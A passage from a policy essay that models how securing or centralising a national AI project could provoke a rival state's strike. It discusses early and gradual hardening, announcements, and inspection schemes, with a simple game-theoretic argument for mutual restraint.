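In this case, centralising the project is enough to make Rival strike, even if theft is as likely as before. Hardening and centralising together make a strike much more attractive, because Rival fears the project more and can destroy it more easily.

Strong security may not require a single site, however. The leading state could guard several data centres in the same way, though each extra site adds cost and gives thieves another target.

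In another online exchange, two people disagreed about whether merging American AI projects into one would make China attempt theft sooner. One thought it would, because China would take a single national project more seriously, and that this would leave the project less time to build its defences. A merged project might also have more staff for spies to recruit if, for instance, the government replaced three laboratories of 100 people each with one project of 1,000.

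The other person replied that one project has less to defend than several with the same total resources, such as one set of software libraries instead of three. Stronger security would also make theft more expensive, and so less attractive to China. They added that an early theft would do little harm because the models would not yet be dangerous or able to automate AI research. The first person accepted that an early theft might matter less, but doubted that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous. They also thought the added expense would deter China less than other thieves, because China is more capable and a merged project would give it more reason to steal.

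Much of the disagreement is about the size of the merged project. If it kept the same 300 people, it would probably be easier to guard, but a government that merged laboratories to win a race would probably expand the project too. Its rival would then have more reason to steal, and more reason to strike if stealing failed.

### Hardening without provoking an attack

A government can reduce these risks by starting early. Suppose Leader's current models are weak enough that Rival puts the chance of a decisive lead at 0.3 even without theft. Leader could then make theft impossible without pushing Rival past its 0.4 threshold for a strike. If Leader waits until that chance has risen to 0.6, the same measures could provoke a strike. Brundage also argues for starting early because secure chips, data centres and staff clearances take longer to arrange than the time between one model and the next,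 whereas AI may be able to speed up much of the later safety research.

Starting early does not remove the danger by itself, because Rival will still be unable to steal a more frightening model when one arrives. But it gives Rival more time to adapt, for instance by isolating its nuclear command networks or strengthening its own AI industry. If those preparations cut Leader's chance of a decisive lead without theft from 0.6 to 0.4, Rival would have no reason to strike even if it could steal nothing. Leader therefore benefits from these defensive preparations and has a reason not to obstruct them.

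Gradual steps work in a similar way. Leader could first adopt measures against terrorists and criminal groups, which do little to stop a capable state, and add the measures aimed at Rival later. In the example, Leader could reduce the chance of theft from 0.6 to 0.4 before Rival reached its threshold. Leader would not know exactly where that threshold was, so it would have to watch Rival's reactions between steps. Rival would also have longer to steal the current model. Leader may prefer that to a strike, but it should finish protecting its most dangerous models before it trains them.

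Whether Leader should announce the changes is harder to judge. If Leader hardens its project in secret, Rival stays calm because it still expects to steal the model, until its spies fail. If Rival can still strike at that point, it has to decide in a hurry, and it may take the secrecy as a sign that Leader is seeking domination. An announcement avoids that shock, but it also tells Rival when it will lose the chance to steal the model. Leader would do better to announce the measures together with something that reduces Rival's fear, such as limits on military use of the model or an offer of supervised access. If this cut the loss Rival expects from domination by a quarter, from 100 to 75, its threshold would rise from 0.4 to about 0.53, and the hardening in the example would no longer provoke a strike.

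Barnett and Scher similarly want rivals that threaten to sabotage each other to explain which actions will bring a response, avoid large jumps in severity, and have clear ways to step back. They also suggest that states could agree to monitor each other's projects. The Treaty on Open Skies is a precedent, since it let its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory.

Katzke and Futerman cite research which found that arms control treaties are rare mainly because the access states need to confirm that a rival is complying can also endanger the rival's security. They think superintelligence may be easier to monitor than most AI, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can already see. States could also keep the chips that run military AI at other sites, so that inspectors would learn little about their armed forces. Whistleblowers, outside auditors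 and features built into the chips could provide further evidence of whether a state is complying.

AI Frontiers is less hopeful about counting chips and data centres. It notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025, and that DeepSeek had spent much less on it than American companies spent on their leading models. Satellites can show that Leader is building a large data centre, but not whether its researchers have found a better method.

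Leader could also let Rival question its models under supervision. When one participant in the online debate suggested limited access of this kind, another objected that Rival could not tell whether it was using Leader's best model or a deliberately weakened one. A third hoped that tools for outside access might solve this, but the objector suspected that it would be hard to build confidence without leaking information. A commenter elsewhere suggested that if spies have already penetrated much of the AI supply chain, governments may have fewer secrets left to protect and so find it easier to accept imperfect inspections.

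Imperfect inspections may be enough if both sides badly want to avoid a race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state scores 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If p is the chance that the other state shows restraint, a state scores 10p on average by showing restraint and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, and would rise to one half if mutual restraint were worth only 3.

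Better monitoring can also make restraint less likely at first. Clark reports that this can happen in the earlier model of two firms whose research risks a shared disaster. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a firm that would have stopped at once may now wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. The model is about firms, not governments, but it is a reason to prepare inspections thoroughly before relying on them.

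Some proposals go much further. In AI 2040, a plan for delaying superintelligence discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors envision the United States and China being very open about their AI research to prevent a race.

Inspections can calm Rival only if the facts are reassuring. If inspectors confirm that Leader is 12 months ahead and needs only nine months to gain a decisive advantage, Rival will know its fears are justified. Leader would then have to accept some limit that Rival could check, such as pausing its most dangerous research or giving Rival access to the finished model before month nine.
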